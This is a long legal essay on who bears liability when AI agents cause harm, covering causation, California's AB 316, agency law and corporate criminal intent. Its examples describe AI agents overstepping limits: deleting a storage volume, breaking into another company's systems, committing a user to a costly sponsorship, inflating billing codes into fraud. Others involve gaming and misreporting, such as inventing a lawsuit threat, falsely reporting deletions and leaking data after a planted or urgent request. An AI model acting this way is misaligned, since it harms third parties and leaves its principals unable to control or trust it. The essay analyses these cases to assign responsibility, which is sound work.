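A company doesn't have to foresee every detail of an accident to be liable for it. The California State Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI liability, gives a hypothetical example. To save money, a company skips recommended safety checks on navigation software for self-driving cars. One of the cars meets an unmarked road closure, accelerates instead of stopping, and injures a pedestrian. The analysis treats the harm as foreseeable because navigation software has to cope with closed roads, even if nobody could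 have predicted that the car would accelerate.

The analysis of factual cause is less careful. It is based on the claim that the accident would not have happened without the defective software. But the company's mistake was skipping the checks, so the pedestrian would need to show that the checks would have found the fault.

A defendant who creates a foreseeable risk may still not be liable if a superseding cause comes between the defendant's act and the harm. The classic candidate is a free and deliberate human act. Chockler and Halpern discuss an example from Hart and Honoré in which one person drops a lit cigarette near a forest. As the fire is dying out, a second person deliberately pours oil on it, and the forest burns down. Hart and Honoré hold that only the second person caused the forest fire. In Chockler and Halpern's model, the first person is also a cause, provided the second would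 not have started a fire anyway.

One could argue that an AI agent's unexpected step relieves its developer or user of responsibility in the same way, because the agent chose the step from several options and no human told it to. The PocketOS agent's decision to delete a storage volume would then be like the oil, and whoever created the token would be like the person who dropped the cigarette.

But the person with the oil has no connection to the smoker, whereas the agent was carrying out a task for PocketOS. People use agents to avoid specifying every step, so they should expect some steps they didn't plan. Even a deliberate human act doesn't always break the chain of causation. If a stranger plants instructions in the boiler firm's enquiry form, the CRM company can hardly excuse its lack of a filter by blaming the stranger, because a filter is meant to stop such instructions. Similarly,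 someone who carelessly gives an agent too much access can't easily use the agent's misuse of it as an excuse.

The remaining steps are those so strange that no reasonable precaution would have covered them, and fewer steps count as strange as experience grows. In early May 2026, OpenAI might have called it unforeseeable that test agents would exchange messages and reach the internet, but it could not easily have said so by 7 July, when it restarted the tests. In *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection expects harder cases in future, in which the owner did not want what the software did and no one can trace the software's action to a human design choice.

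### California's AB 316

California has ruled out the simplest version of the superseding-cause argument. AB 316 added *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which the privacy group EPIC lists as effective from 1 January 2026. Under this section, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used artificial intelligence" that allegedly caused harm may not argue in their defense "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff."

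The section leaves two things open to the defendant:

- "Any other affirmative defense, including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability"
- "Other evidence relevant to the comparative fault of any other person or entity"

The bill was a precaution, since the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no example of a defendant winning with the autonomy argument. In the closest attempt it cites, Air Canada argued that its website's chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A British Columbia tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay a passenger the chatbot had misinformed. A letter from the University of San Diego (2025) urging the governor to sign the bill compared AI to a dangerous dog, whose negligent owner cannot shift the blame to the dog.

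Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, worried that courts might exclude all evidence about how an AI system behaved, even when relevant to causation, foreseeability or someone else's fault. The committee replied that plaintiffs would still have to prove every part of their case and that defendants could still present evidence in response. Legislators later wrote this into the bill.

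The statute bars a company from arguing that "the agent did it by itself", but its exceptions allow the argument that "nobody could have foreseen that the agent would do this". A good lawyer could turn much of the first argument into the second. According to the Assembly's analysis, the bill is meant to block the claim that an AI acted unforeseeably, yet the statute expressly allows evidence about foreseeability. The law firm Baker McKenzie reads the statute more narrowly, as rejecting only the idea that autonomy in itself breaks the chain of causation, which fits the wording better. Under this reading, a court could not treat an AI agent like the person with the oil merely because it acted autonomously, but it could still ask whether the particular step was foreseeable. No court appears to have decided the point yet.

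The second exception matters when several parties share the fault. The CRM company could blame the office manager's vague instruction, and the boiler firm could blame the CRM company's settings. But "person or entity" presumably doesn't include software, so neither could ask the court to assign 40 percent of the fault to the agent.

### How people assign causes

Judges and jurors often rely on common sense when they decide what caused a harm. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested how people apply that common sense to AI agents. They ran five online experiments, the first with 50 people and the others with about 160 each, all from the UK or the US.

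Participants read about an AI system that hacked hundreds of bank accounts after a conversation with a user called Henry Brown. They then rated each party from 0 to 100 for causality, blame and foreseeability, and rated how likely the harm would have been without that party. Versions of the story differed in who chose to hack the bank. In one experiment, the AI gave the instructions and the human did the hacking.

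The table shows average causality ratings. The effect size, *d*<sub>z</sub>, is the average difference between the two ratings divided by how much that difference varies from person to person. Researchers usually call 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Scenario | Human | AI | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| User asks for money; AI decides to hack (first experiment) | 42 | 80 | 0.78 |
| User asks for money; AI decides to hack (second experiment) | 51 | 80 | 0.69 |
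| User orders the hack; AI carries it out | 82 | 62 | 0.52 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hack | 48 | 78 | 0.58 |
| AI orders the hack; human carries it out | 84 | 56 | 0.67 |
| AI asks for money; human decides to hack | 93 | 27 | About 1.8 |

The last effect size comes from the reported test statistic, because the figure of -0.28 printed in the paper is inconsistent with it.

When only one party had chosen to hack, participants gave that party the higher rating. When one party ordered the hack and the other carried it out, the human got the higher rating in either role. A human was always rated higher than an AI doing the same thing. For example, a human who decided to hack was rated 93, and an AI that did so was rated 80. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI following orders as having little autonomy, whereas a human could refuse. Letting the AI choose its own goal as well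 as its method made no significant difference to its rating.

Their fourth experiment added the AI's developer. In one version, the developer discovered before release that the AI could attack banks, and released it anyway to beat competitors. In the other, the developer never ran the security tests. Participants rated the developer's causality and blame similarly in both versions, although the first looks like recklessness and the second more like negligence. Adding the developer lowered the user's ratings and left the AI's largely unchanged. The size of these effects is hard to check because the paper's results section for this experiment repeats text from the next one.

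The fifth experiment described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, participants gave the user a causality rating of 25, compared with 51 in the second experiment, where the user did the same thing but the AI was a single system. The two ratings come from separate groups of participants, which could explain some of the gap but probably not all of it.

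### Should coders follow common sense?

People's judgments of shared responsibility can follow a sensible pattern. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of social science research, describes an experiment in which groups played a triangle-counting game. It reports that Chockler and Halpern's responsibility measure predicted participants' judgments of responsibility better than a simple but-for model did. Halpern adds that, according to later research, people also consider how many ways a contribution could become decisive.

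The measure fits the bank-hacking results much less well. If the hack needed both the user's request and the AI's action, each has degree of responsibility 1, and dividing the AI into two necessary components leaves the user's degree at 1. Participants may have doubted that the request was necessary. In the first experiment they rated the chance of the harm at 38 out of 100 without the user and 16 without the AI, perhaps because another user could have made the same request. But that doubt doesn't explain why their rating of the user fell when they read about the AI's components.

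A coder who followed common sense would probably choose "AI" as the main cause at PocketOS, where the agent chose the deletion, and "human" for the espionage campaign, where people chose the targets. Both labels are reasonable, but they mostly record who chose the harmful act, so a database that also has a field for intent would record much the same information twice. Its "cause" field would also omit the credential and the backups. The label might also depend on whether the news report called the software "an AI agent" or described its parts, as the fifth experiment suggests.

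It is also unclear whose common sense a coder should follow. According to Carro and Lagnado, earlier studies found that people blamed self-driving cars more than the humans involved, blamed a farming robot less than a human who made the same decision, and judged AI and human agents in healthcare about equally. Carro and Lagnado's five experiments all used the same fictional bank. They caution that people might judge differently if the instruction to hack were part of a security test, as it was at OpenAI and Anthropic.

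Coders would do better to list each contribution and ask whether the harm would have happened without it, and to use the NESS test or a simple model when there were more causes than the harm needed. Surveys of common sense are more useful for predicting how a jury might react. They could also help database editors check how readers interpret a label, since someone who sees "AI" in the cause field may assume the user had little to do with the harm.

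## When does agency law bind a principal to an AI agent's acts?

If one of the boiler firm's engineers drives through a red light on the way to a job and injures a cyclist, the firm owes the cyclist damages, even if the owner chose and trained the engineer well and was asleep at the time. The claim rests on the relationship between the firm and its employee. Agency law determines which relationships have this effect. An AI agent also does work for someone else, so that relationship looks like an obvious candidate.

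The standard American statement of the rules is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary by the American Law Institute that courts often follow although it is not a statute. Under its definition, which *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) quotes, the principal must show assent that the legal agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the legal agent must consent. If an owner asks an office manager to order parts and the manager orders them, they have created an agency relationship without signing anything.

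In contract, the legal agent's authority determines whether an outsider can hold the principal to a deal the agent made. In tort, the principal's liability for an injury usually depends on whether the legal agent was an employee doing their job, so the firm must pay the cyclist even though the engineer had no authority to run the red light.

### Software as an instrument

Under the Restatement, software cannot be a principal or an agent. Kolt quotes a comment that classifies computer programs, "at present", as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Kolt points out that "at present" leaves room for a different rule later. Kolt also notes that the Restatement cites only one article in support and ignores earlier scholarship that disagreed.

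Statutes on electronic commerce take a similar approach. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), a model law that almost every American state has adopted, uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. Two such programs can form a contract even if no human knows about it. The drafters' notes describe the program as a tool whose acts count as those of the person using it, because a tool has no will of its own. The drafters also anticipated that artificial intelligence might one day act autonomously, and left courts free to interpret the definition accordingly. The federal E-SIGN Act upholds contracts made by electronic agents only if the program's action is "legally attributable" to the person to be bound, but doesn't specify when it is.

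Treating an AI agent as its user's instrument makes it easier for outsiders to enforce contracts but harder for them to recover for injuries. If a purchasing clerk orders 400 valves against instructions, the firm can sometimes escape the contract by proving that the clerk lacked authority. Under the instrument view, an order placed by a program is the firm's own, much as if the owner had typed the wrong quantity into a form. In tort, an employer is liable for an employee's carelessness even if the employer was careful, but the user of an instrument is generally liable only for the user's own carelessness.

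### An email to a supplier

Suppose the boiler firm owes its parts supplier $18,000, and the owner tells the firm's AI agent, "Get this bill down." The AI agent writes to the supplier from the firm's purchasing address. It claims that the firm's lawyers have found two years of double billing and will sue on Friday unless the supplier takes $4,000 off. It adds that if the supplier agrees, the firm will buy all its parts there for the next two years. The firm has no lawyers, and the supplier did not double bill. The supplier pays an accountant $1,500 to check its invoices, finds nothing, and grants the discount anyway to avoid a lawsuit.

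The supplier may now have a contract claim to enforce the two-year promise and a tort claim to recover its losses from the lie. It could also ask a court to undo the bargain because the lie induced it to agree. A useful first step is to work out what would happen if the office manager had written the email.

Actual authority covers whatever a legal agent reasonably believes the principal wants, based on the principal's words and conduct. It extends to acts "necessary or incidental" to the principal's goal. A manager whose employer wants a smaller bill can haggle, ask for time to pay or get quotes from competitors. She can't reasonably conclude that she may invent a lawsuit or commit the firm for two years, unless perhaps her employer has praised such bluffs before. A court would struggle to apply this test to an AI agent because it depends on what the agent believes, a question Kolt calls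 challenging and controversial for such software. The court could instead ask what a reasonable person would have understood from "Get this bill down", and would probably conclude that the employer authorised neither the invented lawsuit nor the two-year commitment.

The supplier cannot see the owner's instructions, though, and apparent authority protects outsiders in that position. The principal is bound if the outsider reasonably believes that the legal agent has authority and the principal's conduct led to that belief. The manager's own assurance is not enough. But if the owner gave her the purchasing address and honoured the deals she made from it, the supplier can reasonably believe that she has authority to promise future orders. The same facts would support the supplier if the AI agent had been making those deals. If the email ended with a line disclosing that software wrote it, the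 supplier might have had reason to check an unusual promise before relying on it.

Under the instrument view, a court would not need to find apparent authority to bind the firm to the promise, because the email would be the firm's own. The firm's best defense would then be the ordinary contract rule that a party cannot enforce an offer that was obviously a mistake.

For the lie, the main doctrine is respondeat superior, under which an employer is liable for wrongs that an employee commits within the scope of employment. An employee here is a legal agent whose principal controls, or has the right to control, how the work is done. An act falls outside the scope if it is part of a separate course of conduct in which the employee does not intend to serve the employer at all. Lawyers call this a "frolic", after an English judge's 1834 remark about a servant on "a frolic of his own". A small deviation,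 such as stopping for coffee between jobs, is a "detour", and the employer remains liable.

The manager lied to save the firm money, so she was within the scope of her job. If she had threatened the supplier to get a free boiler for her sister, she would have been on a frolic, outside that scope. But an employer can sometimes be liable even for an act that doesn't benefit it. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* (Cheong, Hua and colleagues) cites *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), in which a drunken sailor returning to his ship opened valves on a dry dock and damaged it. Flooding the dock did nothing for his employer, the government, but the court held it liable because harm of this general kind was a foreseeable risk of housing a crew there.

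The AI agent's lie was also a step towards the owner's goal. But respondeat superior requires an employee who has committed a tort, and under the instrument view the AI agent is not an employee. The supplier would have to show that a person or company was at fault, for example because the owner ignored earlier lies in the AI agent's emails. As Gabison and Xian explain, principals can also be liable for their own carelessness in selecting or supervising whoever does their work.

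The owner's response on Monday morning can change all this. A principal who learns the material facts and accepts the benefit of an unauthorised act ratifies it, and the act then has the same effect as if the principal had authorised it beforehand. An owner who knows that the lawsuit was invented and keeps the $4,000 has probably ratified the email. The owner can't keep the discount and reject the two-year promise, because ratification applies to the whole transaction.

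An owner who believed the story about double billing has normally not ratified the lie. However, the Restatement protects only principals who were unaware that they lacked the facts, so an owner who sees "saved $4,000" in a daily summary and knowingly doesn't read the emails behind it may not be protected. Ratification is perhaps the easiest of these doctrines to adapt to AI agents, since it depends on what a human knew and did afterwards. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, mention a company head who accepted the mistakes of AI tools by honouring the wrong prices they had quoted to customers, whether or not a court would have required it.

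Agency law also attributes a legal agent's knowledge to the principal, which lawyers call imputation. Suppose the supplier mentions in its reply that it has recalled a faulty valve. If the manager reads this and forgets it, the law still treats the firm as knowing about the recall, because keeping track of parts is her job. There are exceptions, such as when the legal agent is working against the principal. If the AI agent reads the reply and files it, the law is less clear. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, the firm has received the message even if no human has noticed it, but receiving a message is different from knowing its contents. Kolt adds that working out what an AI agent "knows" is an open scientific question. Unless courts extend imputation to software, a firm could reduce what it legally knows by having software read its messages.

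### Moffatt and Mobley

The two best-known cases about companies' responsibility for such software settle little of this. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger asked the airline's chatbot about discounts after a death in the family. The chatbot told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days, but another page of the airline's website ruled out claims after travel. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal awarded him about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

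The tribunal relied on the tort of negligent misrepresentation, although Desai and Riedl describe the chatbot as promising a price, which suggests a contract. It held that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate and that the passenger had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer. It treated the chatbot as part of the website, so it did not have to decide whether software can be a legal agent or an employee. The airline said it would comply. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts.

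*Mobley v. Workday* is closer to agency law, but the alleged legal agent is a company. Workday sells software that employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley sued it in 2023, claiming its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, as WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026) reports. Workday was not the employer, but federal discrimination statutes also cover an employer's agents, and in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to continue on that basis. Assuming Mobley's factual claims were true, as she had to at that stage, she found it plausible that employers had delegated a traditional part of hiring to Workday, because its software could reject applicants or move them forward.

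No court has yet found that Workday discriminated or that it was in fact the employers' agent. In June 2026 a judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against the company (Sellers, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, 2026). More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination claim. Workday asked the court on 10 November to break up that group (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026), and the hearing is set for 9 March 2027 (Mills, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, 2026). In its filing, Workday describes itself as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they ..." and argues that each customer switches on and configures the features itself.

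### Whose legal agent?

Workday's argument about its customers raises a question that also matters for the supplier. The boiler firm's owner set the goal of a smaller bill. Suppose the CRM company's system prompt tells the AI agent to negotiate firmly and not to accept a first refusal, and the laboratory that trained the model rewarded it for persistence. All three influenced the email, but the owner could not see or change what the other two had done. Cheong and colleagues argue that agency law assumes one principal and one legal agent, whereas an AI agent has several controllers who may want different things.

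Under agency law, several principals can appoint one legal agent together, and a legal agent can appoint a subagent if the principal consents. But the owner and the CRM company never agreed to run a negotiation together, and the laboratory does not know this supplier exists.

*Mobley* suggests a simpler arrangement, in which the CRM company is the firm's legal agent and the software is the CRM company's instrument. *AI agent agency*, a text on Cheong's website, also treats the party that deploys the system as the legal agent. This removes several objections, because a company can consent, owe duties and pay damages. The CRM company would probably count as an independent contractor, because the firm decides what it wants and the CRM company decides how its product works. A principal can be bound by a contract that an independent contractor makes with authority, but usually isn't liable for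 the contractor's torts. The supplier might therefore enforce the two-year promise against the boiler firm and sue the CRM company over the lie.

The CRM company would reply, like Workday, that it only supplied software. This defense is more convincing if the firm wrote its own negotiating rules and switched off the approval step. It is less convincing if the CRM company advertised an automatic negotiator and kept control of the settings, because it then looks more like someone the firm hired to negotiate. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) cites the law professor Anat Lior, who thinks that the leading laboratories are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, and that companies hosting or deploying the models may deserve a share.

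### Using agency law without applying it

The scholars who use agency law most do so without claiming that AI agents are legal agents. Kolt uses it to identify where delegation to software is likely to go wrong. One of his examples is an AI agent told to make $1 million on a retail platform from a $100,000 investment. The instruction doesn't specify which platforms it may use, whom it may sell to or how. Human legal agents also receive incomplete instructions, and the Restatement requires them to interpret those instructions reasonably and sometimes to ask for clarification. Kolt doubts that the usual ways of controlling legal agents will work on software, since bonuses and the threat of losing a licence don't motivate it and it can act too fast for anyone to monitor.

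Desai and Riedl treat agency law as a list of harms to avoid through engineering. They are more optimistic than Kolt, partly because of application programming interfaces (APIs), the fixed sets of commands through which one program uses another. An API can block an AI agent's action outright, which the law cannot do to a dishonest employee. In the supplier case, a purchasing system could reject any commitment above $1,000 that a person had not approved. But the lie and the promise were in the text of an email, and an API that sends emails does not normally check whether what they say is true. This approach also fails when an API accepts a harmful command, as Railway's did in the PocketOS deletion.

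Desai and Riedl also want developers to train AI agents in a legal agent's duty of loyalty, which they find current practice lacks. That would help an owner whose AI agent favours a supplier that pays the agent's developer a commission. It would not have helped the supplier in this case, because the lie was told for the owner's benefit. Kolt sees this problem and argues that AI agents should be loyal to a wider set of social interests as well as to their users.

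Cheong and colleagues doubt that AI agents can perform a legal agent's duties, which include keeping confidences and reporting honestly. In one set of tests they cite, AI agents disclosed 124 emails containing data such as Social Security numbers and medical records after someone other than the owner presented the request as urgent. In another, an AI agent told a researcher that it had deleted certain names, although they were still in the text it was working from. Cheong and colleagues add that liability can't deter an AI agent, because it has no money, reputation or freedom to lose.

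These are good reasons not to trust an AI agent as one would trust a lawyer, but weaker reasons to excuse its principal from liability. The duties of loyalty and disclosure protect the principal, and the supplier's claim doesn't depend on whether the AI agent kept the owner informed. Nor does respondeat superior depend on deterring the employee, who often couldn't pay. It gives the employer a reason to choose and supervise people carefully, and it could give a company the same reason to supervise software. Cheong and colleagues accept that liability should fall on whoever can best manage the risk. Their objection that several parties share control is stronger, because someone still has to decide which of them is the principal.

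### Sorting cases by interaction

Yao tries to decide this by looking at how the person and the AI agent worked together. His framework borrows a different body of law for each kind of interaction:

| Interaction | Yao's example | Borrowed doctrine | Who tends to be liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use: a person directs every step | A calculator or a search query | Product defects and failure to warn | The maker, if the tool is defective |
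| Collaborative planning: the AI agent pursues a person's goal | An AI agent agrees to an expensive sponsorship | The test for independent contractors | The developer or deployer, unless the user controlled or approved the means |
| Collaborative planning: a person follows the AI's advice | Lawyers file a brief citing invented cases | Professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation | The professional or the developer, depending on how openly the system showed its uncertainty |
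| Autonomous drift: the AI agent replaces the person's goal | A companion chatbot comes to encourage self-harm | Frolic and detour | The developer, under strict product liability |

The sponsorship case is real and resembles the email to the supplier. In March 2026 the *New York Times* reported that Sebastian Heyneman had asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. When he said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

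Yao would have a court classify the harmful step by checking the logs for a human goal and a chain of subgoals or tool calls leading from it to that step. The court would also check whether the step was within the AI agent's permissions, and whether it was risky enough to need confirmation. In Davos and in the supplier case, the harmful step served the user's goal, so Yao would class both as collaborative planning. The user set only the goal, like a client hiring an independent contractor. Liability would therefore shift towards the companies that let the software make threats or large commitments without human confirmation.

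This fits how people use AI agents, but it departs from the ordinary test in one important way. Yao emphasises that the user did not control the means, whereas under the Restatement a *right* to control them can be enough to make someone an employer. The boiler firm's owner could have required approval for every email but didn't. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver's warning that people could avoid liability by failing to control the AI programs they operate. Yao partly addresses this by reducing the protection for users who knowingly grant an AI agent blanket authority.

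The comparison with a frolic is also imperfect. A human employee on a frolic has a private purpose, such as getting a boiler for her sister, and she remains liable for what she does. Software has no private purposes and can't pay damages, so Yao looks instead for a missing link in the log between the act and the assigned task, and holds the developer liable in the employee's place. But Anthropic's experiments showed that written reasoning can be a poor record of why a model acted. If a court relied on the subgoals that an AI agent declared, an agent that explained every step as part of its task would never appear to have departed from it.

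### If an employee had done it

The legal difference between employees and software matters most when an AI agent does something that would clearly be a wrong if a person did it. eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026) quotes the law professor Gabriel Weil on the Hugging Face attack. He writes that OpenAI would be liable if one of its employees had broken into Hugging Face's systems, but that current law does not treat a break-in by an AI agent the same way.

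Weil is right about the difference, but the human case is less certain than he suggests. An employee who breaks into another company to cheat on an internal test may not be trying to serve the employer, who wants an honest result, so OpenAI could argue that the employee was on a frolic. Hugging Face could answer that the assigned work was hacking, so a break-in was a foreseeable risk of the job, much as in the case of the sailor and the dry dock. A court might well agree with Hugging Face, but it would have to consider the employee's purpose first.

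With an AI agent, the claim fails at an earlier point, because respondeat superior applies only when the employee has committed a tort. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* explains that a tort is a breach of a legal duty, and software has none, so strictly speaking it can't commit one. Courts could instead ask whether the same conduct would have been a tort if a human had done it. The Institute objects that this encourages courts to overlook important differences between people and AI systems, and it prefers to give AI agents legal duties of their own. Such a duty would let a court find the break-in wrongful and hold a company liable for it, but it wouldn't determine which company.

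Until the law changes in one of these ways, Hugging Face would probably have to show that OpenAI itself was careless. The attack would be only part of the evidence, and OpenAI's decision to restart the tests after the warnings in May, June and early July would matter more. No ruling is imminent, because Hugging Face's chief executive said at the end of July that the company would not take legal action for now. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve its documents, according to Axios. Ryan Calo, another law professor quoted by eNCA, expects foreseeability to be easier to prove in later cases.

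## When does a company have a guilty mind through an AI agent?

A civil court can hold OpenAI liable if it was careless. Most serious crimes also require a guilty mind, and a company has no mind of its own. Courts and legislatures therefore treat something else as the company's state of mind, such as one employee's intent or the way the whole business operates. They developed nearly all of these rules with human employees in mind.

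An article on Mondaq, a website that republishes legal commentary, gives the example of a struggling hospital that has an AI agent choose billing codes and send invoices to the government, with instructions to maximise receipts and obey the law. After several months, the agent works out that the hospital needs more money to survive and starts choosing codes that inflate what the government pays. Health care fraud is a federal crime if someone commits it "knowingly and willfully", and no human at the hospital has done so. Now suppose the hospital had given the same job and instructions to a billing clerk, who inflated the codes for the same reason.

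### Borrowing an employee's intent

In American federal courts, the clerk's guilt would usually make the hospital guilty too. The leading case is *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909). Two of the railroad's traffic managers had secretly refunded part of a sugar company's freight charges, which Congress had made a crime. The railroad objected that a fine would punish its innocent shareholders. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction and saw every reason to fine a company "because of the knowledge and intent of its agents", meaning its legal agents. *Corporate Criminal Minds* (Diamantis, 2016) explains that American courts had adapted the idea from respondeat superior in tort.

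The prosecution must show that the employee committed the crime within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The hospital's instruction to obey the law would not be a defense. The rule can apply even to a company that the employee cheated. In *United States v. Sun-Diamond Growers*, which Diamantis discusses, a lobbyist defrauded his employer to make illegal payments to politicians who were his friends. The court upheld charges against the employer because the lobbyist might also have meant to help it, although the judges thought the company looked more like a victim.

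Mondaq quotes a 2009 appeals court ruling that corporate criminal liability "depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees". If an AI agent does the billing, there is no employee intent to attribute to the company. A court could treat the AI agent as an employee and its functional intent as a guilty mind, but no American court appears to have done so.

A more conventional option for prosecutors is to look for a human who learned what the AI agent was doing. If the finance director notices the jump in receipts, works out the reason and lets the billing continue, a court can impute her knowledge to the hospital. According to Just Security, prosecutors can also sometimes prove a guilty mind through wilful blindness, in which a defendant deliberately avoids learning the incriminating facts. But if nobody at the hospital suspects anything, there is neither knowledge nor wilful blindness,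 even if that is because the hospital has replaced everyone who would have been suspicious.

### The directing mind

English law starts from a narrower rule, set out by the House of Lords in *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1971). A Tesco store had advertised washing powder at a reduced price, run out of the cheaper packs and charged a customer the full price. The manager had failed to check the shelves. Tesco had a defense if it had taken proper care and the fault lay with "another person". The Lords held that the manager was another person, because only those at the top of a company, such as its directors, make up its "directing mind" and count as the company itself.

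Under this rule, replacing the billing clerk with an AI agent doesn't change the hospital's liability, because the clerk was already too junior to make the hospital guilty. The rule let large companies escape conviction long before AI agents existed. Diamantis describes an English case in which a ferry sailed with its bow doors open and capsized, killing nearly 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but the manslaughter prosecution failed because no single person had been grossly negligent. Diamantis blames respondeat superior for that result, although the English courts applied the narrower directing-mind rule.

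Replacing people with software matters more near the top of a company. If the hospital's board lets an AI agent set billing policy, a decision that used to reveal a director's state of mind is no longer made by a human.

Parliament widened the rule in the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, which lets prosecutors look lower in a company's hierarchy for a guilty person. If a senior manager commits an economic crime, such as fraud or bribery, while acting within their actual or apparent authority, the company is guilty too. The Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in 2025, extends this to all offences, including computer hacking. A senior manager is anyone with a significant role in running the whole business or a substantial part of it, whatever their job title. But the 2023 Act defines a senior manager as "an individual", so an AI agent that runs a department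 doesn't qualify, and prosecutors must still find a guilty human.

### Adding up what people know

Some American courts have combined the knowledge of several employees. The best-known case is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). On 31 occasions a customer withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by handing several checks, each for less than that, to a single teller. Banks had to report cash withdrawals above $10,000, and this bank reported none of them. In simplified form, the bank's knowledge might have been spread out like this:

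- A teller knows that the customer cashed several checks together and left with $15,000.
- A supervisor knows that checks cashed together count as one withdrawal.
- A compliance officer knows that the bank must report any cash withdrawal above $10,000.

The bank must therefore report this withdrawal, although none of the three has drawn that conclusion. The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, another a second and another a third, "the bank knows them all". The appeals court approved this instruction. Without this rule, a company could avoid knowing its duties by dividing them among enough people.

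Knowledge can be added up across employees because facts combine like the premises of an argument, but intentions don't combine this way. Suppose the hospital's finance director wants higher receipts and its IT manager wants to remove manual checks. Together these wishes make fraud more likely, but they don't amount to an intention to defraud anyone. The bank's offence also required wilfulness, which the court allowed the jury to infer from evidence that included the bank's flagrant indifference to its reporting duties, rather than by adding up employees' intentions.

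Other courts have resisted combining even what different employees know. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), a civil fraud case, a federal appeals court refused to infer a guilty state of mind by combining facts that innocent employees knew separately. Diamantis thinks the collective knowledge doctrine makes the problems of respondeat superior worse.

Whether the collective knowledge doctrine can apply to an AI agent depends on whether the software's data count as company knowledge. The hospital's AI agent has read the treatment records and chosen the codes, so its logs contain everything needed to see that the invoices are false. If only human knowledge counts, the hospital knows less each time software replaces a member of staff. If the logs count too, the hospital "knows" millions of lines that no one could have read, and almost any error in them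 becomes a knowing one. A court might instead count only what an ordinary review would have found, but that standard would be closer to negligence than to knowledge.

### Culture and systems

Under Australia's federal Criminal Code of 1995, a company has the intent, knowledge or recklessness that an offence requires if it authorised or permitted the offence, even tacitly. Prosecutors can prove this through the board or a senior manager. They can also show that the company's culture "directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to non-compliance", or that the company failed to maintain a culture that required compliance. "Culture" includes policies, rules and regular practices as well as attitudes.

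The culture rule still largely applies when an AI agent replaces the clerk. If the hospital praised every rise in receipts and punished staff who questioned invoices, that is evidence against it whichever of them chose the codes. But under a separate rule, the Code attributes the criminal act to a company when an "employee, agent or officer" performs it within the scope of "his or her" job or authority. That wording fits an AI agent badly. Prosecutors might have to argue that the hospital sent the false invoices itself, using software as its tool, or that a human act, such as leaving the billing system running, counts as the criminal act. Australian prosecutors have rarely relied on the culture rule, so there is little case law to help them.

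The Australian law professor Elise Bant goes further. In *Culpable Corporate Minds* (2021) and later writing, she argues that a company's systems, policies and practices embody its intentions, a theory she calls "systems intentionality". A system is a way of getting something done, so we can infer a company's purpose from what its systems do when they run as designed, and its knowledge from the assumptions they rely on to work.

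*Productivity Partners v ACCC*, a consumer case that the High Court of Australia decided in 2024, shows the appeal of this approach. A college that recruited students through paid agents had two checks to catch people who had enrolled without understanding what they were signing. It removed both, enrolments rose, and many people were left owing the government for courses they never took. We can see what kind of enrolment system the college chose to run without examining its executives' private thoughts.

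Bant's approach is the easiest of these to apply to AI agents, because the software is part of the system, but deciding what the system includes is difficult. The hospital designed a process for billing patients, and the design did not include inflated codes. If they continue for a year while receipts rise and nobody intervenes, it becomes reasonable to treat them as part of how the hospital does business, but one bad week is not enough. Bant's approach therefore depends heavily on whether a fault is repeated and how the company responds.

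### The programmer's knowledge

When software makes a decision, a court could also look at the state of mind of the person who programmed it. Singapore's Court of Appeal did this in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a contract case. B2C2 used an automated program to trade on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 a fault cut the exchange off from outside prices. B2C2's program fell back on an emergency price its programmer had set, 10 bitcoin for one ether, and sold ether at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued.

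Quoine argued that the contracts were void because B2C2 knew that the buyers were making a mistake. But no human at B2C2 had been watching the trades. The majority held that what mattered was what the programmer knew at any time from writing the program until the trades were made. The programmer had chosen the emergency price so that the program would always have a price to use, and had not expected to exploit anyone's mistake, so B2C2 won. One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented and would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of such trades.

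The majority's approach made sense because B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning it did only what the programmer had told it to do. The hospital's AI agent has no programmer in this sense. The laboratory trained the model, a software company may have written the system prompt, and someone at the hospital asked it to maximise receipts, but none of them specified the codes. Probably none of them expected fraud either.

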